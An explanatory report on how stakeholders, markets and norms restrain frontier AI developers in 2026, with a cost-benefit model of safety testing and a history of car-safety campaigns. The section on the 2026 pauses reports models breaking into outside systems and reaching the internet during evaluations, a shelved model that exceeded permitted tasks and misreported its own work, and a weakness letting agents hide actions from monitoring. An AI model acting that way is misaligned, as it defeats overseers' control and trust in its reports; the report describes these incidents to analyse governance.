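# Governing frontier AI developers without law: norms, stakeholder pressure and business motives

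## The companies, the people who can press on them, and the means they have

Soft governance influences a company's conduct through expectations, promises, publicity and market pressure, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. It provides much of the restraint on frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Staff, customers, investors and suppliers can stop providing what these companies need. Journalists, campaign groups and other AI companies can improve or damage a developer's reputation. Governments also put pressure on developers without passing laws, through invitations, purchases and public rebukes.

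### The developers at the end of 2026

Five American companies are clearly frontier AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of the rocket maker SpaceX. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are close behind, many of them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number stays small because frontier development is expensive. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only $2.4 billion of it on serving paying customers, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026).

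Ownership differs a good deal among the companies. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, but their founders hold a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares. SpaceX went public in 2026 with a listing that gave Elon Musk dominant voting control. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* reports that the Council of Institutional Investors, which speaks for pension funds, wrote a letter of concern about the listing. In China, a developer needs government approval before it opens a chatbot to the public, whoever owns its shares, so officials there have more power over it than any shareholder or customer does.

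OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explained the form's purpose using Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer. The form imposes only light duties. In Delaware, such a corporation has to report to its shareholders only every other year and may keep the report from the public, though shareholders can sue if they think the company balances profit and purpose badly, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is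 a stress test for public benefit corporations*.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot use their votes to make the company more or less cautious. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $2.01 trillion. The ordinary shares that the public can buy carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single special share carries the other 50.1%, and the seven co-founders decide jointly, with one vote each, how to use it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders choose the remaining directors. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told reporters that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule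 one of the trust's four appointments. In his view, this "watered down" the trust without fundamentally changing how the company works.

OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and may go public in 2027.

Which customers can put financial pressure on an AI company depends on what it sells. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which pay by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Nearly 12,000 of them each spend more than $100,000 a year, and by Grandhi's figures they brought in 74% of revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI grew as a consumer company with ChatGPT, but Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that businesses, once 30% of its sales, now account for most of its revenue. Google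 and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can use it to fund AI, so losing an AI customer hurts them less.

### Some terms

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is a standard example of soft governance. In 2018 the website Gizmodo, citing an anonymous source, reported that Google was helping the US Department of Defense classify drone video. No law forbade the work, but more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and management later announced that Google would leave the project and publish principles for future defence contracts.

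A social norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they believe that others follow it and expect them to. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve of, and the two can differ. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it was concerned about misuse. The Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profits, later held discussions on the practice and advised Salesforce on releasing its own language model. A researcher might well approve of staged release but still publish immediately after seeing every competitor do so.

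A stakeholder is anyone whose support a company needs or whom its conduct affects. A bank that runs its software on Claude, Anthropic's model, is a stakeholder, and so is a family living next to a new data centre. The bank can cancel its contract, but the family has no contract and depends on others to act, such as the newly elected Democrats who have vowed to crack down on data-centre construction.

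Corporate responsibility is the idea that a company owes something to people other than its shareholders, beyond what the law requires. Ortutay reported that Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of what they own. A company that makes such commitments may still test its models carelessly.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make, such as those that seven AI companies gave the White House in July 2023. Ortutay recalls an earlier example, Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which the company displayed prominently in its 2004 prospectus. The motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it.

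### Who can press, and with what

| Group | What it gives a developer | What it can withhold or do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Scarce skill, inside knowledge | Refuse a project, sign an open letter, talk to the press, resign |
| Customers | Revenue | Cancel, use less, write safety terms into a contract |
| Investors | Capital | Decline to invest, attach conditions, vote, sue, sell |
| Insurers | Cover against lawsuits and losses | Refuse cover, charge more, require precautions |
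| Suppliers | Chips, cloud computing, data | Refuse or ration supply, set terms of use |
| Peers | Shared standards, recognition in the field | Copy a precaution or undercut it, hire away staff |
| Press | Attention and reputation | Publish leaks and investigations |
| Campaign groups and academics | Independent testing, credibility | Criticise, rate, organise protests and boycotts |
| Governments acting without law | Contracts, access, prestige | Buy elsewhere, convene, rebuke, threaten a statute |

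Pressure works best when the company would struggle to replace what it could lose. Experienced AI researchers and the most advanced chips are both scarce. A lender who asks for better conduct has less leverage, because the company can usually borrow from another lender.

The groups with the most power may not want to use it. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud supplier, customer and competitor, and it also runs a marketplace for Anthropic's models. According to Grandhi, Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon could press on Anthropic harder than almost anyone, but it profits when Anthropic trains and sells more. Other groups have the public's trust but little to withhold from the companies. In Ebner (2026), a project report from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, companies ranked as the least trustworthy actors in AI governance, largely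 because of worries about profit motives and lack of openness. Academics and civil society organisations ranked as the most trustworthy, but they lacked the power to shape outcomes.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out about work they might object to. Journalists and the public mostly learn about an AI system once it is on sale, while earlier research stays inside the company unless an employee talks. This is why so many successful campaigns, including the one against Project Maven, began with a leak.

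Several groups usually push for a change at once, so it is hard to say which one caused it. In 2018, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's sale of facial recognition software to the police, and hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter opposing it, but Amazon kept selling it. Shareholders proposed resolutions in 2019 and 2020; Amazon tried to keep them from a vote, and they then failed. In June 2020, amid the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling such technology to the police. Amazon and then Microsoft followed shortly afterwards, and Microsoft's president referred to the other two companies' steps. The order of events fits two explanations: the earlier campaigns may have made the companies more willing to act, or the protests might have been enough without them.

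Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), researchers at the American institute RAND, asked in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* what business and civil society could usefully do about AI risks where governments are too slow. They reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and drew on five tabletop exercises, in which players act as decision-makers in an invented crisis. Girven has described a RAND series of two-hour games of this kind, which his team had run 52 times by October 2025 with policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

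Cibralic and colleagues arrived at three roles:

- Managing technical and operational risk where people build and use AI. Frontier developers, cloud companies and high-risk users would keep a separate risk function, fix a route by which warnings travel upwards, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. A small firm would at least name a responsible executive, list its uses of AI and let a person override the system in consequential decisions.
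- Shaping incentives. Large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia would put safety criteria into procurement and due diligence, and so reward developers with sound practices.
- Supporting social stability and public trust. Employers, unions, philanthropies and community organisations would plan for retraining, strengthen local resilience and give people credible information about AI.

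Interviews and games of this type can establish which steps practitioners consider feasible, but not whether a developer would then behave differently, and the RAND researchers call their findings early. *Beyond Regulation*, from the Institute for Sustainable Development (ISDUS), a small body near Washington, objects that the RAND proposals rely too heavily on voluntary corporate governance and on the firms that use AI rather than the firms that build it. That is a little unfair, since the proposals begin with the developers, but nothing in them compels a developer that declines. ISDUS would have chip designers, cloud companies and leading developers agree on minimum standards and deny computing power to anyone who falls short. This would put much more pressure on developers, but it would also require companies whose business is selling computing power to turn away some of their largest customers.

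### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways to put pressure on an organisation. Exit means leaving, as when a customer cancels, an investor sells or an engineer resigns. Voice means staying and demanding change, whether by a question in a meeting, a vote or an open letter. Exit is easy when there is an alternative, but managers who notice the lost money or skill may never learn why people left. People who use voice state their reasons, but doing so demands more of them. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in 2020 after a dispute with management over a paper critical of large language models.

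Managers listen more readily to complaints from people who could leave. But the people most bothered by a problem are often the first to leave, so fewer remain to complain. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and left partly over disagreements about safety. Their departure gave OpenAI a competitor that advertises its caution, but it also removed some of the most worried people from OpenAI's internal discussions.

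Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to press the company through activism or by selling their shares. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, complained that the founders' control leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". Selling affects the company only if enough people sell to lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise new capital. Funds that track a stock index cannot sell on principle while the share remains in the index, and Anthropic is large enough to join several indexes soon. Its customers have more influence, because many have no long-term contract and can cut their use when a competing model improves. But their leaving may not favour safety, since they can switch to a cheaper or more capable model as easily as to a safer one.

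### Why people do not wait for the law

A statute could settle many of these matters, but legislation is slow. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, describes how regulatory institutions were built for a slower pace of technical change, and how experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, what form it will take and which risks it will bring. This uncertainty tempts legislators to wait, which is also risky. Competition will reward safe companies only to the extent that caution is profitable, which limits the case some people make for keeping government out.

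The European Union and California have passed rules for the makers of the largest models, but the US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, reported that comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic AI risk were seen as unlikely within five to ten years, and suggested that decision-makers concentrate on measures that need no federal involvement.

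Companies also contest the content of the rules. In the interview study *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024), experts worried that industry influence would leave AI with weak regulation or none. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and influence over the media in 7. The last two are also a problem for soft governance, which relies on academics and journalists to tell everyone else what the companies are doing.

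Soft pressure and law overlap. Companies often make pledges while legislators are considering a bill, hoping to make the bill seem unnecessary, so the threat of law can prompt voluntary promises. Courts and regulators sometimes accept compliance with an industry's own best practice as good enough, which gives a voluntary standard legal weight. Breaking a promise can also count as deceptive trading. The US Federal Trade Commission takes action against companies that break their published privacy policies, and it could conceivably do the same over promises about AI. Facebook settled such a case in 2011, but the violations continued, and it settled again in 2019 for $5 billion, when its profit for the year was nearly $18.5 billion.

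## When caution pays a company

A company that cares only about profit will take a precaution when it costs less than the company expects to gain from it. Facebook's 2019 settlement cost it about fourteen weeks' profit. Whether a loss of that size changes a company's conduct depends on what better conduct would have cost. The same is true of losses from a boycott or a bad headline.

### The condition

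Take a developer that could test a new model for two more months before releasing it. It will do so if

***C* + *D* < *r* × *L* + *G* + *q* × *S***

The left side is the cost of the precaution, and the right side is its benefit to the company: a smaller expected loss from accidents, some extra business and goodwill, and avoidance of the penalty that outsiders might otherwise impose. The table uses invented values for a company worth $100 billion and an accident that would bankrupt it and do $1 trillion of harm to other people.

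| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Money spent on the precaution: staff, computing, outside testers | $50 million |
| *D* | Profit lost to the delay, including customers who move to a rival and stay there | $550 million |
| *r* | How far the precaution lowers the chance of the accident | 0.5 percentage points (from 1% to 0.5%) |
| *L* | The company's own loss if the accident happens | $100 billion |
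| *G* | Gains in sales, hiring and goodwill | $40 million |
| *q* | Chance that outsiders notice if the company skips the precaution | 20% |
| *S* | What they would then make the company lose | To be worked out |

The testing costs $600 million in all. It lowers the company's expected loss by $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion) and brings in $40 million of goodwill, which leaves the company $60 million short. Outsiders can make testing worthwhile by threatening the company with a loss if they catch it skipping the tests. If they have a 20% chance of noticing, that loss would have to be more than $300 million. If secrecy lowers the chance to 2%, it would have to be more than $3 billion.

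For everyone else, the testing averts $5 billion of expected harm (0.5% of $1 trillion), more than eight times its cost. The company leaves this benefit out of its calculation because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Shareholders of a bankrupt company lose their shares but do not have to pay the remaining claims. If the accident did $10 trillion of harm instead of $1 trillion, the company's calculation would not change. Where the law does not supply the missing incentive to test, soft pressure has to.

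An AI developer bears much of the harm from its ordinary failures. If a model gives a business customer wrong figures, the customer complains, asks for money back and may leave. The developer bears a much smaller share of the harm from very large accidents, and of harm that nobody can trace. For example, victims of a fraudster who writes his messages with an AI model will rarely learn which model he used.

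The leading frontier developers are worth far more than $100 billion. At Anthropic's listing value of $2.01 trillion, lowering the chance of ruin by half a percentage point would be worth about $10 billion to shareholders, so the testing would pay for itself without any outside pressure. A high valuation is therefore a reason for care, but a weaker one than this arithmetic suggests, because most accidents would not ruin the company, and because managers know fairly well what a delay costs but can only guess at *r*.

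*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) concludes from decades of research into industrial disasters that organisations often systematically underestimate risk, and that people inside them often see safety work as an added cost and a source of delay. One of its examples is Boeing, which suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 under business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the MAX-8 version differed in ways that nobody had explained to pilots, and after a series of fatal accidents the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Boeing almost certainly lost more than the safety work would have cost, so a correct calculation would have favoured caution even without counting the deaths.

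Anthropic gave its own description of *L* in its S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company warned that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand, business and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The risks fill nearly a third of the 335-page document, by the count in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote at length about risks to investors and little about risks to everyone else. He is right about the imbalance, but it follows from the purpose of a prospectus, which is to tell buyers what could make their shares lose value. A prospectus covers harm to other people mainly when that harm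 could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new rules for the company.

### Motives for caution

Customers will pay for safety when it makes a product more reliable. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned", where "aligned" means doing what people intend. It supported the claim with a new test of whether a model goes beyond what its user authorised when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its released products, and Astra never did. A business that uses a model to update its customer records has an obvious reason to choose one that makes only authorised changes.

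OpenAI designed that test itself, however, and an outside test had a less favourable result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Reliability also protects the user more than anyone else, since a model that faithfully helps a fraudster is reliable for the fraudster.

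Reputation is a second motive. Anthropic's depends partly on that of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which the company listed among the risks to its business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But a company profits from a reputation for care only if outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American AI start-ups. Many of them valued scientific rigour, but their investors and clients often lacked the knowledge to appreciate it or cared more about business priorities. So the entrepreneurs marketed their companies with hype that they disliked and tried to keep up their standards in private. Frontier developers sell to better-informed buyers than most start-ups do, but a bank that buys access to a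 model still cannot inspect how the developer trained it, and precautions that customers cannot see add little to *G*.

Caution can also help with recruitment, since some researchers prefer an employer they consider responsible and may accept lower pay to work there. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson modelled companies that let socially minded employees correct social ills and that keep part of the value this creates. Bad rules leave more for such a company to correct, so it may profit by lobbying for them and then being a "good citizen" under them. Corporate responsibility can therefore make society better or worse off, depending on what political influence costs.

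Some founders care about the harm to others for its own sake. In the worked example, a founder who counted even 2% of the $1 trillion would add $100 million to the right side, and the testing would go ahead. Founders with voting control, such as Anthropic's, can act on their convictions without fear that shareholders will replace them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". But conviction can also favour speed, because a founder who believes that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead may consider delay dangerous.

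A company may also be careful in order to pre-empt regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) analysed this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Consumers who want stricter rules have to organise before they can influence politicians, and organising is costly. If an industry voluntarily restrains itself enough beforehand, a law would add too little benefit to justify the cost of campaigning for it.

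Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth $100 million, and the campaign for it would cost $30 million. If the industry volunteers measures worth slightly more than $70 million, the public has no reason to campaign, because the law would add less than the $30 million needed to win it. The industry does only about 70% of what the law would have required, and the public does about as well as it would have with the law after paying for the campaign. If organising costs only $5 million, the industry has to offer more than $95 million. Campaign groups can therefore raise the voluntary standard by being ready to campaign, even if they never win a law.

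Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for this in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. Voluntary restraint may have other explanations. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, called the sudden spread of voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious", but he also suggested that pollution might be a sign of inefficient production, so that cutting it saves money.

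When companies pre-empt regulation with voluntary measures, the public can end up with weaker protection than it could have had. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a study in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Responses in an experiment are weaker evidence than votes or laws, and the programmes concerned the environment rather than AI. Still, the finding about full participation may matter for AI, because a handful of frontier developers can all sign a pledge much more easily than hundreds of chemical plants can.

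### Whether responsibility pays

A review of 167 studies published between 1972 and 2007 found a small positive correlation between how responsibly companies act and how much they earn. This is weak evidence that responsibility raises earnings, because profitable companies can afford to be more generous, and talented managers may be good at both making money and acting responsibly.

Flammer (2013), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, found a way around this problem. She collected 2,729 proposals on social and environmental matters that shareholders of American companies voted on between 1997 and 2012. A company where such a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9%, so which of the two adopts it is close to chance. Any later difference in their performance is therefore probably an effect of the proposal. Only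 61 proposals came within five percentage points of the 50% threshold, and about three quarters received less than 20% support. Flammer therefore used all the votes, fitted one curve to the results below the threshold and another to those above it, and measured the jump between the two curves at the threshold.

On the day of the meeting, share prices rose 0.92% more when a proposal narrowly passed than when one narrowly failed. These votes do not bind management, and companies carried out about 52% of the proposals that passed. Dividing 0.92% by 0.52 gives a gain of about 1.77% for a proposal that a company carries out. Sales and labour productivity also grew in later years, which Flammer took as a sign that customers and employees had responded.

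This is good evidence that responsibility can be profitable, but only responsibility of a limited kind. The proposals asked for measures such as a non-discrimination policy or lower carbon emissions, and none of Flammer's examples would have required a company to hold back its main product. The gains were also larger at companies that had done little before, so a developer that already has safety staff and a testing programme should expect smaller gains from its next precaution.

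Some of the gain may also come at competitors' expense. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2016), in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, applied the same method to the rivals of the companies that voted. Rivals had lower share returns when a proposal narrowly passed than when one narrowly failed, and higher responsibility scores the following year, especially where competition was strong. This offers some hope that one careful company will pull others along, but it also suggests that the first company to move may lose its advantage once the others catch up.

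The political scientist David Vogel was more sceptical in *The Market for Virtue* (2005). He argued that responsibility makes business sense for some companies in some circumstances, for example when a company sells to ethically minded buyers or has a famous brand that activists can attack. Many consumers say they would pay more for ethical products, but far fewer do, and plenty of irresponsible companies prosper. Companies will therefore act responsibly only as far as it is profitable, and Vogel thought that going further usually requires government. His view is compatible with Flammer's results. Cheap improvements that customers and staff notice can raise profits, while an expensive precaution against a rare disaster may still be unprofitable for the company.

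### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they could legally have continued. OpenAI paused first, in the summer, after its models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on models it meant to deploy, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

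The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident and wanted time to strengthen its defences. It stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause of 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

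OpenAI does not appear to have said what this pause cost, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $6.5 billion on computing for purposes other than serving paying customers, or about $36 million a day. If a company with similar costs left all of that computing idle for 11 days, it would waste about $400 million. OpenAI may well spend more per day, but it also used some of its machines for the security tests during the pause.

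By November, investors valued OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion. A $400 million pause would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an accident that would destroy the company by about one in 3,000. If the accident would wipe out only 5% of the company's value, the pause would have to lower the chance by a little over half a percentage point. After two serious incidents in three months, a manager who cared only about profit could easily have believed that a pause would reduce the risk that much. The estimate leaves out any ground lost to rivals, though an 11-day pause is short.

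OpenAI also showed restraint by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. This was not the model in the September incident. In internal tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off". She explained in an interview relayed by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* that developers want a model that persists when it meets an obstacle, but a persistent model is more likely to overstep its limits.

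Shelving the model was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding work without help, and OpenAI dropped it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But customers still had new models to buy. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and said that others were on the way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The decision therefore delayed OpenAI by between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have released the shelved model.

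Concern for safety may have been the whole reason, but several commercial motives would have led to the same decision. A model that misreports its own work is a worse product. OpenAI had also just advertised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope, and a successor that did worse on that point would have embarrassed the company. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower AI development.

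Liability is another business reason for caution. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If OpenAI had released a model after its own tests showed the model exceeding its permissions, anyone harmed by the model could have used those tests in court.

There are signs that OpenAI also wanted to head off regulation. A spokesperson said that people want to know AI is being developed safely, that this starts with what companies themselves do, and that OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The company was also preparing its stock market listing, and another break-in would have been hard to explain to investors. It has since postponed the listing, but private investors in its new funding round had the same reasons to worry.

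A stronger test of conviction would be an expensive precaution that no customer, regulator or investor was likely to hear about. Such cases seldom become public, and the few outsiders with access have found problems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Such reviews raise *q*, the chance that outsiders notice.

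Anthropic's halts followed a similar pattern. Some of its models had reached outside organisations' systems during misconfigured security evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its results show no obvious cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considered slow by Anthropic's standards. He attributed the slowdown to weaker models, data retention problems and perhaps the season, and did not mention the pauses.

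The same commercial explanations apply to Anthropic, and the planned share sale may have mattered more there than at OpenAI. Anthropic filed its prospectus eight weeks after the post, so another incident that autumn could have lowered the price of one of the largest listings in history. The company also had to warn investors that people harmed by its models might sue.

Anthropic has been much less willing to accept a long delay. It had already dropped a pledge to pause, and thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and by his account the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Outside evaluators add a little to *C*. Slowing down when its rivals don't would add to *D*, because by Anthropic's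 own account it could then lose its place among the leading developers.

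## How other industries changed under social pressure

Anthropic's argument that one company cannot be careful alone has a precedent in the debate over car safety. In 1955 the doctor C. Hunter Sheldon wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that no carmaker could introduce a complete safety programme by itself. He proposed a national body to keep unsafe cars off the market. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the airbag, Congress passed a law creating a federal safety agency in 1966, but carmakers did not find that airbags attracted buyers until around 1990.

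American carmakers came under similar pressure over air pollution and climate change, and researchers have traced all three campaigns with the same model.

### Why established industries resist

Transition studies is research on how whole systems of technology, industry, rules and habits change over decades. The petrol car, for example, depends on refineries, filling stations, mechanics and traffic law, and millions of people live in suburbs they can reach only by driving. Anyone who wants to replace the engine has to deal with all of these.

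Frank Geels, who developed the field's best-known model, distinguishes three levels. The regime is the established system of technology, companies, rules and habits that serves most people today. Niches are protected spaces, such as military contracts or subsidised trials, where a new technology can survive while it is still expensive or unreliable. The landscape is the wider background that no company controls, including wars, oil prices and population growth.

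In 2002 Geels illustrated the model with the change from sailing ships to steamships. Early steamers burned too much coal to compete on long ocean routes, so they worked on rivers and in harbours, and later carried mail with government subsidies. These niches gave engineers time to improve the engines. Mass emigration to America and the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869 then increased demand for the kind of transport steamers did well. In Geels's account, an established system gives way when background conditions strain it and an alternative is good enough to replace it.

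Established companies usually resist change. Penna and Geels (2014), in *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)*, describe four things that make it hard for an industry to change: its shared beliefs, its sense of identity and mission, the rules that apply to it, and its technical skills. Carmakers had also sunk money into engine factories and supply chains. They could not tell which cleaner technology would succeed, and a company that invested in hydrogen would lose its investment if buyers chose batteries instead.

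Buyers rarely push an industry to take such a risk. A driver who buys a cleaner car pays all of the extra cost but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so the first push tends to come from campaigners, the public and politicians.

### The issue life cycle

The issue life cycle, a model by Caetano Penna and Geels, describes how this pressure builds and how an industry responds.

| Phase | Activists, public and politicians | Industry |
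|---|---|---|
| 1. The problem emerges | Small groups raise concerns; the public and politicians barely notice | Ignores the problem or plays it down |
| 2. Public concern rises | A movement forms, press coverage grows, politicians express worry and set up committees | Disputes the evidence, forms a common front, makes small improvements |
| 3. Political debate | Specialist committees hold hearings and investigations; a few committed consumers buy alternatives | Promises voluntary action, stresses cost and difficulty, quietly explores radical solutions in the laboratory |
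| 4. Substantive policy | The issue reaches national leaders, who may pass demanding laws; agencies enforce them | Fights the rules, while individual companies invest in alternatives and the common front cracks |
| 5. The market changes | Ordinary buyers want the solution, or taxes and rules make it the better purchase | Competes to supply it and makes it part of the industry's mission |

During the first three phases, the pressure mostly threatens a company's reputation and political standing, so the company responds mostly with public relations and lobbying. Geels and Penna (2015) developed this part of the model in *Societal problems and industry reorientation*, a study of car safety. Their list of usual early responses includes denying the problem, calling other matters more urgent, stressing doubts about the cause and dismissing critics as uninformed. Small technical improvements can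 also help a company resist pressure, because they make a law seem unnecessary.

Deeper change also comes in steps. A company first hedges, improving its existing product while it explores alternatives. It then diversifies, selling the new technology in small markets while the old one still brings in most of the money. It changes its core beliefs, mission and business model only when it fully reorients. According to Geels and Penna, top managers go this far only to comply with regulation or because they see a chance to profit. A company with a head start may ask for tougher rules, since they raise its competitors' costs.

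Issues do not always advance through the phases in order. *A typology of issue evolution* (Bigelow, Fahey and Mahon, 1993) described three other paths. On a halted path, the issue stops advancing because pressure weakens and the industry resists harder. On a skipped path, intense outside pressure moves the issue past one or more phases. On a cyclical path, the issue moves back and forth as pressure and resistance rise and fall.

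### Car safety, 1900–1995

In the first decade of the twentieth century, the carmakers' association lobbied for national regulation of cars. Congress saw no need, and the association lost interest as state laws became more similar.

For the next half-century, police officers, driving teachers and safety associations were mainly responsible for safety. They blamed almost every accident on the driver and asked for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful driving. In 1936 President Roosevelt's Accident Prevention Conference concluded that engineering would protect drivers better than law enforcement could. It urged carmakers to change their cars voluntarily instead of waiting for the government to require it, but they ignored it. Road deaths reached 40,000 in 1937. As Geels and Penna point out, harm becomes a social problem only when people identify it as one, and hardly anyone yet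 saw these deaths as a problem of car design.

Personal persuasion led to a few improvements in car safety. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who treated facial injuries from crashes, got Walter Chrysler's attention, and the 1937 Dodge had less dangerous knobs and handles. Studebaker added similar features in 1939. The Second World War interrupted this work, and the established carmakers did not resume it.

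Better evidence had a more lasting effect. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, led research at Cornell's medical school into how crashes injure people. In 1954 his group documented that people were dying when car doors burst open and they fell out, and manufacturers began to install safer latches. By the end of 1955, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and General Motors (GM) had agreed to offer seat belts as an option. Doctors wanted much more, and that year the American College of Surgeons called for stronger doors and seats, interiors that absorb energy, and adequate belts. The American Medical Association urged the president to seek a national regulator.

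Ford then marketed its 1956 cars on their safety. They had safer door latches and a steering wheel less likely to injure the driver's chest, and buyers could add padded dashboards and seat belts. In Ford's own survey, 60% of the public had heard and understood the message, and buyers ordered far more belts than the company had expected. But Chevrolet, GM's main brand, sold far more cars than Ford early in the model year, and Ford quietly changed its advertising theme.

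Many people in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell". One company's results in one year are poor evidence for that, because buyers may have preferred the Chevrolet for other reasons. Some Ford executives thought the company would have sold even fewer cars without the campaign. The conclusion still gave other carmakers a reason not to try selling cars on safety.

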